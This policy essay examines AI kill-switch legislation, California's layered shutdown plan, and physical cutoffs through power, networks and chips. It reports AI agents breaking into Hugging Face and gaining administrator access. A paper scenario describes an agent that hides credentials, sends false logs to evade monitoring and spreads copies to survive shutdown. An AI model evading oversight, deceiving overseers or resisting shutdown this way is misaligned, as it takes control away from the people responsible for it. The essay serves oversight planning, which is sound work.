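Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead of shutdown controls, according to Giella. The July incident partly supports him, since OpenAI's shutdown worked once staff used it and the more serious failures were in monitoring and decision-making. This is a good argument for adding a monitoring duty, but shutdown controls are still needed because companies have to build them before a model starts to resist.

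DW raises the opposite worry, that future models may be able to bypass a kill switch. It adds that the law would still depend on the cooperation of private companies. Any order to a company has that limitation, and a fine cannot stop a model that the company no longer controls.

The sponsors also deny that their bill would hold back innovation. Lieu told CNBC that it would not slow companies down in building models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers with reliable shutdown controls will win more customers. Lieu and his office cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to maintain such controls. As they describe it, the poll covers the companies' duty to have a switch, which is less controversial than the government's power to order its use.

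### Rival bills

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act leaves the decision to use the switch with the companies. This avoids much of the problem of government abuse, but it would not help if a company refused to stop a profitable model. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 16, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, would address an earlier step by having the government's standards institute, NIST, develop standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access.

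The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on the same day as Lieu and Moran's bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill concentrates on transparency, audits and incident reports, and as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in those areas. On November 19, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, summarized a version that would keep state laws offering more protection, but she had not published the text by the end of the month. Lieu says he would reject any bill that made federal standards a ceiling, because states could then no longer set stricter rules.

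## California's plan for layered shutdown

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, almost two years before Lieu and Moran introduced their federal bill. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every modified version the developer controlled. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability for their customers' models. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, but the attorney general could have asked a court for one. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, the bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from January 1, 2026, required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

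Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, calling it too stringent and restrictive, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. He also argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. That argument looks weaker since July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, one of the developers the bill targeted, broke into Hugging Face. The shutdown duty might have helped in part, because a company must know where every version of a model is running to stop them all, and OpenAI at first overlooked one.

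SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped the shutdown duty. According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill is narrower than its predecessor and sets no particular standards for developers' safety plans. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state may learn of a dangerous model this way, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop the model.

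After the summer's incidents, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order called for experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) listed outside evaluators working inside AI companies and a mandatory emergency shutoff among the proposals under consideration. The state's Government Operations Agency released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

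### Several brakes instead of one switch

The report recommends that each developer write a Risk Containment Protocol, a plan for intervening at four levels: the computing power a model uses, the agents running on it, access inside the company, and deployment to customers. In *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*, McCormick (2026) recounts how Newsom explained this approach at a conference on December 1. Newsom said the industry had talked about a kill switch for years, but "no one can find it". He wanted "an emergency brake that can throttle" a model and slow it down before anyone has to stop it.

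A single switch fits poorly because a developer uses the same model in several ways at once. Customers send it questions, employees write software with it, and agents run experiments on it overnight. In practice, the four levels could work like this:

| Level | Possible intervention | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Limit or end customers' access | The company's own agents |
| Internal access | Withdraw the model from some teams or systems | Customers' use, and agents already running |
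| Agents | End their runs and cancel their credentials | Ordinary questions and answers |
| Compute | Reduce or remove the chips the model runs on | Copies on computers the company does not control |

Smaller steps also make it easier for someone to act early. If OpenAI's on-call staff had rehearsed an intervention at the agent level, they could have cut the agents' access to their message board on June 27 without ending the whole test. An engineer who is unsure whether an alert is serious will more readily take a step that loses an hour's work than one that takes a product away from millions of people.

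The drawback is that someone has to choose the right level, possibly before anyone knows what is wrong. A protocol should therefore include a default for such cases, and the safest is to stop everything the suspect model is doing. Knight Capital's technicians had no such default and kept looking for the right repair while the losses grew.

Having several levels also adds less safety if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose a company can stop its internal agents by cancelling their credentials or by cutting off their chips, and each method fails one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, both methods fail one time in a hundred. But if both also depend on a login system that is down one time in fifty, the company fails to stop the agents about three times in a hundred (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03). Agents that gain administrator access, as OpenAI's did on July 19, might disable such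 a shared system deliberately.

### Who checks the brakes

Under the proposal, an independent verification organisation, which assesses AI systems for safety, would test each protocol, and a senior official would certify it. Newsom had already signed two laws to establish this kind of oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for the verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

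This goes further than the European Union's Article 14, which requires a means of stopping a high-risk system but does not require measuring whether people can use it in time. A useful test would be an unannounced drill at night that timed each step until the last agent stopped and recorded which services failed as a result. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post by the Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, gives the reason: an order is "a paper control" if nobody can carry it out or nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems.

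The value of the test depends on who hires the tester. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verification organisations. If developers could choose among competing testers, they would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Certification can also become an empty formality, as it did at Knight Capital. Requiring the certificate to state the stopping time measured in the last drill would make it harder to sign without reading.

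### When the state could order a shutdown

Under the report's proposal, the developer would normally use its own shutdown protocol. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had a credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe or a major loss of control, and the developer could not or would not act. The order would take effect at once, and a court would review it afterwards.

The second condition makes the power a backstop for cases where a company "would not act." In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of a federal order, but it disputed that they were dangerous. Whether it met this condition before the order depends on whether acting means doing what officials want or only what the danger requires. The power would not have helped against the July break-in while nobody knew whose agents were involved. In a case like that, the state would need earlier reports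 and better monitoring more than the power to give orders.

It is harder for officials to respond when a company fails to carry out its own protocol. An order backed by penalties may persuade a company that is refusing to comply, but it won't help by itself if the company's controls have failed. Officials would then need someone else, such as the owner of a data centre, to act.

The report names only "the state" as the decision-maker. That could mean the governor, who can proclaim an emergency, or the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports. It could also mean the attorney general, who enforces SB 53 and is suing OpenAI over the July break-in. Klaassen and Frazier had asked in October who would trigger a kill switch, and California has not yet answered. The choice affects response time, because an agency with technical staff on duty could act sooner than a governor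 who needs a briefing first. It also affects security, because a night engineer ordered to shut down a major model must be able to verify the order. A forged one would be an easy way to cause a worldwide outage. Legislators would need to name an office, a deputy and a way to authenticate the order.

### Reporting clocks

The state can't order anything until it knows about the problem. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The November report proposes shortening the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and keeping the 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these two laws and a similar one in Illinois all concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

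The last column shows how many actions agents could take before a report was due if they kept up the July 11 pace of one every 11 seconds.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Actions before the report is due |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | SB 53, ordinary incidents | About 118,000 |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act | About 23,600 |
| 48 hours | California proposal, ordinary incidents | About 15,700 |
| 24 hours | SB 53 and the proposal, urgent cases | About 7,900 |

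All of these deadlines are too long for officials to stop an agent during an attack. The theft at Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours from the first stolen data to the last recorded action. Even if OpenAI had recognised it immediately, a report sent at the 48-hour limit would have left the state ten hours to read it, decide and act.

A shorter reporting deadline is more useful when the warning comes early. OpenAI's staff identified the message board on June 27. A 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, the day after the theft began, whereas a 48-hour deadline would have expired on June 29, giving the state more than a week before the theft to ask why the tests were continuing. But a deadline applies only if the law counts such a discovery as an incident. SB 53 mostly requires harm first, so the definition of an incident may matter more than the length of the deadline.

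Incident reports also have to contain information officials can use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Officials who receive only a brief notice without logs could hardly judge whether a catastrophe was imminent.

### Objections and replies

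Shutting down a model before a court hears the company reverses the usual legal order. An official who is wrong could take a service away from millions of people, and a later ruling would not restore the lost working days. But American law already allows officials to act first when waiting would be dangerous. In 1981, the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials halt hazardous surface mining at once and hear the owner afterwards. That precedent is less reassuring about evidence, because a mine inspector can see an unstable slope, while an official judging an AI model would depend largely on records held by the company. Independent evaluators inside the company would reduce that dependence, and a court deadline measured in days would limit the harm from a mistake.

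The Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" is a matter of judgment, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret it under pressure. The report's conditions are more precise, but people could still disagree widely about what counts as "credible", "imminent" or "major". A purely numerical trigger, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading, would be hard to write because no single number measures how dangerous an agent is. Legislators could instead list observable events that create a presumption of emergency, such as a developer's failure to show within an hour that its escaped agents have stopped. Officials could still act on other evidence, but they would have to justify doing so.

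A state order would also reach far beyond California. It could disconnect a hospital in Ohio or a bank in Germany, whose patients and customers have no vote in California. The June export-control order similarly ended up shutting out every user. Companies might argue that only Congress can regulate a service sold across state lines.

California has an advantage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there, so the state would be giving orders to companies within its reach about decisions they make there. Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts, states have political opportunities and perhaps a moral duty to protect their citizens. Newsom has called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum standard for national rules, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations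 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). These replies make a fair case for a state acting first, but they don't address the hospital in Ohio. Throttling would help, as would a duty, whenever the danger allows, to warn customers and give essential services time to switch to a fallback.

### What the legislature has done

By December 8, 2026, the legislature had passed the laws on verification organisations and auditors, but no law requiring a containment protocol or letting the state order a shutdown. Legislators introduced several bills on December 7. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines two of them, AB 1 and SB 27, and writes that they carry out the report's recommendations and in places go further.

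AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would strengthen SB 53. It has a section on emergency shutdown and would place evaluators inside companies. Its threshold for covering a model would be 10²⁵ training calculations, a tenth of SB 53's. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill with Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author, which improves its chances of passing.

SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would apply controls much earlier. The November report recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and development, make them wait before using new models for that research, and possibly limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects serious objections to its main provisions. Of the other two bills, SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, and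 SB 13 appears to build on AB 1.

Newsom leaves office in January. He said on December 1 that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

Timing may be a bigger obstacle than winning enough votes. California's legislature normally can't act on a bill until 31 days after its introduction, and an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgent law can take effect immediately, but only if two-thirds of each house votes for it. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has asked the governor to call a special session or use existing powers instead. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think states offer the best chance of fast action (*Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). They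 also report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as summer 2027, about six months before an ordinary law passed that year would take effect.

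## Cutting off electricity, networks or chips as a last resort

The four levels in California's plan all lie within the company that runs the model. If that company can't or won't stop the model, the job passes to whoever controls something else the model needs, such as its chips, building, network connection or electricity.

In November, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a short guide to these mechanisms. It sorts them by "intervention level", from the hardware and the building up to the networks and software through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more owners, meaning the people with technical control of the mechanism, who may have no connection to the company that built the model. Owners can act narrowly or broadly at any level. On the network, they can block one address or cut the connections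 between many. In a data centre, they can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions cause more disruption for people who have nothing to do with the incident.

How broad a cutoff needs to be depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or withdrawing an account may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several owners who may never have spoken to one another may have to take broad action together.

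Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials may need to know before they issue an order: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive mechanism that would stop it, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A government could draw up the contact list now, at little cost. The origin of an incident is harder to establish. When Hugging Face shut out the agents that had broken in, it still didn't know whose they were.

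### Six rungs

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper from October, arranges much the same mechanisms in six steps of escalation. It puts cutting the electricity grid last because that is the most costly and least precise response.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
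| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the site's operator | Many private firms have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
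| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Cutting grid power matters only if the five earlier measures have failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why they might: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. In an ordinary malfunction, all four would happen together only through very bad luck. But a capable system working against its operators would try to bring them about, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. Planners therefore can't assume that a power cutoff is unlikely to be needed just because the other measures would have to fail first.

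### A licensed model on rented machines

The paper's scenario is deliberately undramatic, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. In it, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it at a colocation centre, a building where companies rent space and power for servers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

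Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs so that the firm's own monitoring raises no alerts.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much here. A mid-sized firm would probably earn less from the system than the bill's $500 million threshold. The developer might well exceed the threshold, but it doesn't control the machines.

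That leaves the operator of the building, who may be able to disconnect the rented servers in minutes. But the operator would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look normal, perhaps based on a report from a hospital several states away. That decision would be easier if the contract allowed immediate suspension on a verified government warning, or if the operator were promised that it wouldn't have to compensate the customer if the warning was wrong.

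### Finding the machines and the authority to stop them

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could currently cut off an escaped AI system's electricity both quickly and legally. They identify five reasons such an order could fail, including the difficulty of locating the hardware, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

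Investigators tracing an attack usually start with an internet address, which may belong to an innocent company whose server the agent has taken over. They have to work back from there to the machines running the model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible than training sites.

New grid rules might help officials find large data centres faster, although regulators are writing them for another purpose. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) describes draft criteria under which NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, would register sites that draw 20 megawatts (MW) or more and contain at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Officials with access to the register would know where the larger data centres are and whom to call. They still wouldn't know which models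 run there, and smaller sites would not appear. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that energy rules could force more disclosure, and that they would be most useful where dangerous AI depends on large, concentrated and visible sites.

Officials who have the right address still need legal authority. Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". A judge can order an operator to shut down, but someone must first assemble evidence and file a case, while the agent keeps working.

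The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that local governments, when approving a data centre's energy supply, reserve a binding right to reduce it or temporarily shut it off in an emergency. The purpose is to keep power flowing to residents during events such as a heatwave. To use the clause against a runaway AI, a city would need broader wording and someone able to judge whether a warning about the AI was real.

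Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders go to AI companies and not to landlords, network carriers or utilities.

### Data centres that kept running

Data centres are built to survive a power cut. When the voltage drops, batteries immediately supply the computers until diesel generators start. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid, and northern Virginia has had several such events.

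On July 10, 2024, at about 7 p.m., a device that protects a high-voltage line against lightning failed. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, which caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 MW moved to backup power. Many of them count disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third drop and did not return for hours. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, 60 data centres were involved.

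A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when another line failed in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m., according to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to switch, bringing the total to about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on PJM's system. Operators reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

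In the Power Magazine article, a data centre engineer writes that such a facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Nobody was trying to stop the computers in either case, though, and the grid was still there for the sites to reconnect to. A substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025 comes closer to a deliberate cut. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environment agency, reports that data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days. How long a site could keep running after an official cut would depend mainly on its fuel supply and on whether anyone stopped further deliveries.

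Some sites don't get all their power from the grid. Gaffney (2026) reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion of SpaceXAI's AI complex. Those turbines would keep running if the utility cut off grid power.

The US government relies on data centres' ability to run without the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Officials can already ask data centres to leave the grid, but this arrangement is useful because the computers keep running on backup power.

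A data centre may therefore be better protected from a power cut than any other customer on its line. A utility that cut off a whole substation could leave homes and clinics without power while the AI system kept running. Cutting off several large sites at once would also disturb the grid, as the July event did, unless grid operators reduced generation to match. To stop the computing, someone has to shut down the generators and batteries too, which usually means getting into the building or persuading its operator. That returns officials to the fourth rung, and if the operator cooperates, they hardly need the sixth.

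### Chips that need permission to run

A control built into the chips would work whatever the source of the electricity. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall (2026) reports that Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a "keep-alive" signal. Every chip in a data centre would need to receive a message from the authorities each minute, and would stop working if none came.

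Chips that need a recurring signal to keep running would work like a chemical reactor's fail-safe valve, which moves to a safe position when it loses its control signal. Each chip would stop within a minute of its last signal, so responders would not have to find the machines, and backup generators would not keep them running. Officials could also stop only the chips the system was using, if each chip had its own signal and they knew which chips those were.

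But every service that ran on these chips would depend on the signal. If a cable broke or the sender's computers failed, hospitals and banks could lose their AI systems a minute later, even if their own equipment was working. Allowing a day between signals would make such accidents rarer, but a shutdown could then take up to a day. Whoever controlled the signal could also switch off a rival's or another country's computing, so foreign buyers would have good reason to choose chips without this control. An AI system that stole the means of sending the signal could keep itself running. Even if governments agreed on a design, chips already in use without the control would keep working for years. Nitzberg himself calls an AI kill switch "more of an aspiration than a reality".

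### If the system has already spread around the world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three measures that the United States might still be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, if a hostile AI were already running in many countries. The assumed threat is an imminent catastrophe that endangers people in general and the survival of the US government.

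The most violent measure is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics on the ground, but one warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts it to a tenth. Large computing sites may be especially well shielded, whereas the power grid is exposed, so the attack could hurt the people fighting the AI more than the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer thinks meeting all the conditions for using this option may be extremely unlikely.

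Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer found no reliable way to do it.

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that data takes between networks. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Names.** The government could disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States and the other three in allied countries, so this looks the most feasible. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
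- **Physical connections.** People could disconnect exchanges and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges, along with private links and satellites, and the rest would find other paths.

Any of these would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate the search.

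The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the hostile system needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. The hunter's owners could give it whole data centres, while its target would have to steal computing power. That advantage might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other options, but also as highly speculative and capable of getting out of control themselves.

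He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning with other countries essential. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his conclusion doesn't cover them. He suggests that authorities might cut power to a group of data centres or a region, instead of using a nuclear pulse, if they can identify specific targets.

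### When pulling the plug works

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull." It also quotes President Trump, who is confident that people will "always have something to stop" the machines. Vox suggests that a rogue AI could copy itself so widely that stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

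Every copy of a model needs chips and electricity somewhere, so people can in principle stop any particular machine. That may not stop the system, which could be running on other machines by the time they arrive. In an interview with Hall, Vermeer called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do", but he thought local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

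Physical shutdown is a dependable last resort if responders know where every copy is running, someone with access to each site is willing to stop its generators as well as its grid supply, and responders finish before the system can set itself up elsewhere. The July 2026 tests roughly met these conditions, because OpenAI ran the models on computers it controlled. Even when a company controls the computers, it may be unwilling to shut them down. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors.

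The timing test also applies to pulling the plug. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself on new hardware faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order. Suppose an agent needs a day to break into another data centre and start a copy there. Responders who have a contact list and a standing agreement with the operator might stop it in three hours. If they need three days to get a court order, the copy will already be running in the other data centre.

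The number of sites matters just as much, because one missed copy may be enough to restart the spread. If responders have an independent 95% chance of finding and stopping each copy, they will stop all of 20 copies about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 100 copies, that chance falls below 1%.

The number of sites that responders might have to cut off is growing. Data Center Dynamics reports that Dominion, the utility that serves northern Virginia, had contracts to supply 40 gigawatts to data centres in December 2024, 88% more than in July. Not all of these data centres will be built or will run AI. Large new sites are fairly easy to find, which helps responders as long as the strongest models need them. As smaller sites become able to run a strong model, there is less reason to be confident that a cutoff would work.

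Open-weight models further weaken shutdown as a last resort, because nobody has a list of the copies. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. If that gap holds, a closed model released in December 2026 could have an open counterpart by March 2027. Officials could still stop a runaway agent that existed only on a few known servers. But closing the original developer's data centres would no longer remove the underlying capability, and a runaway agent that used open weights could start again elsewhere without having to steal them.
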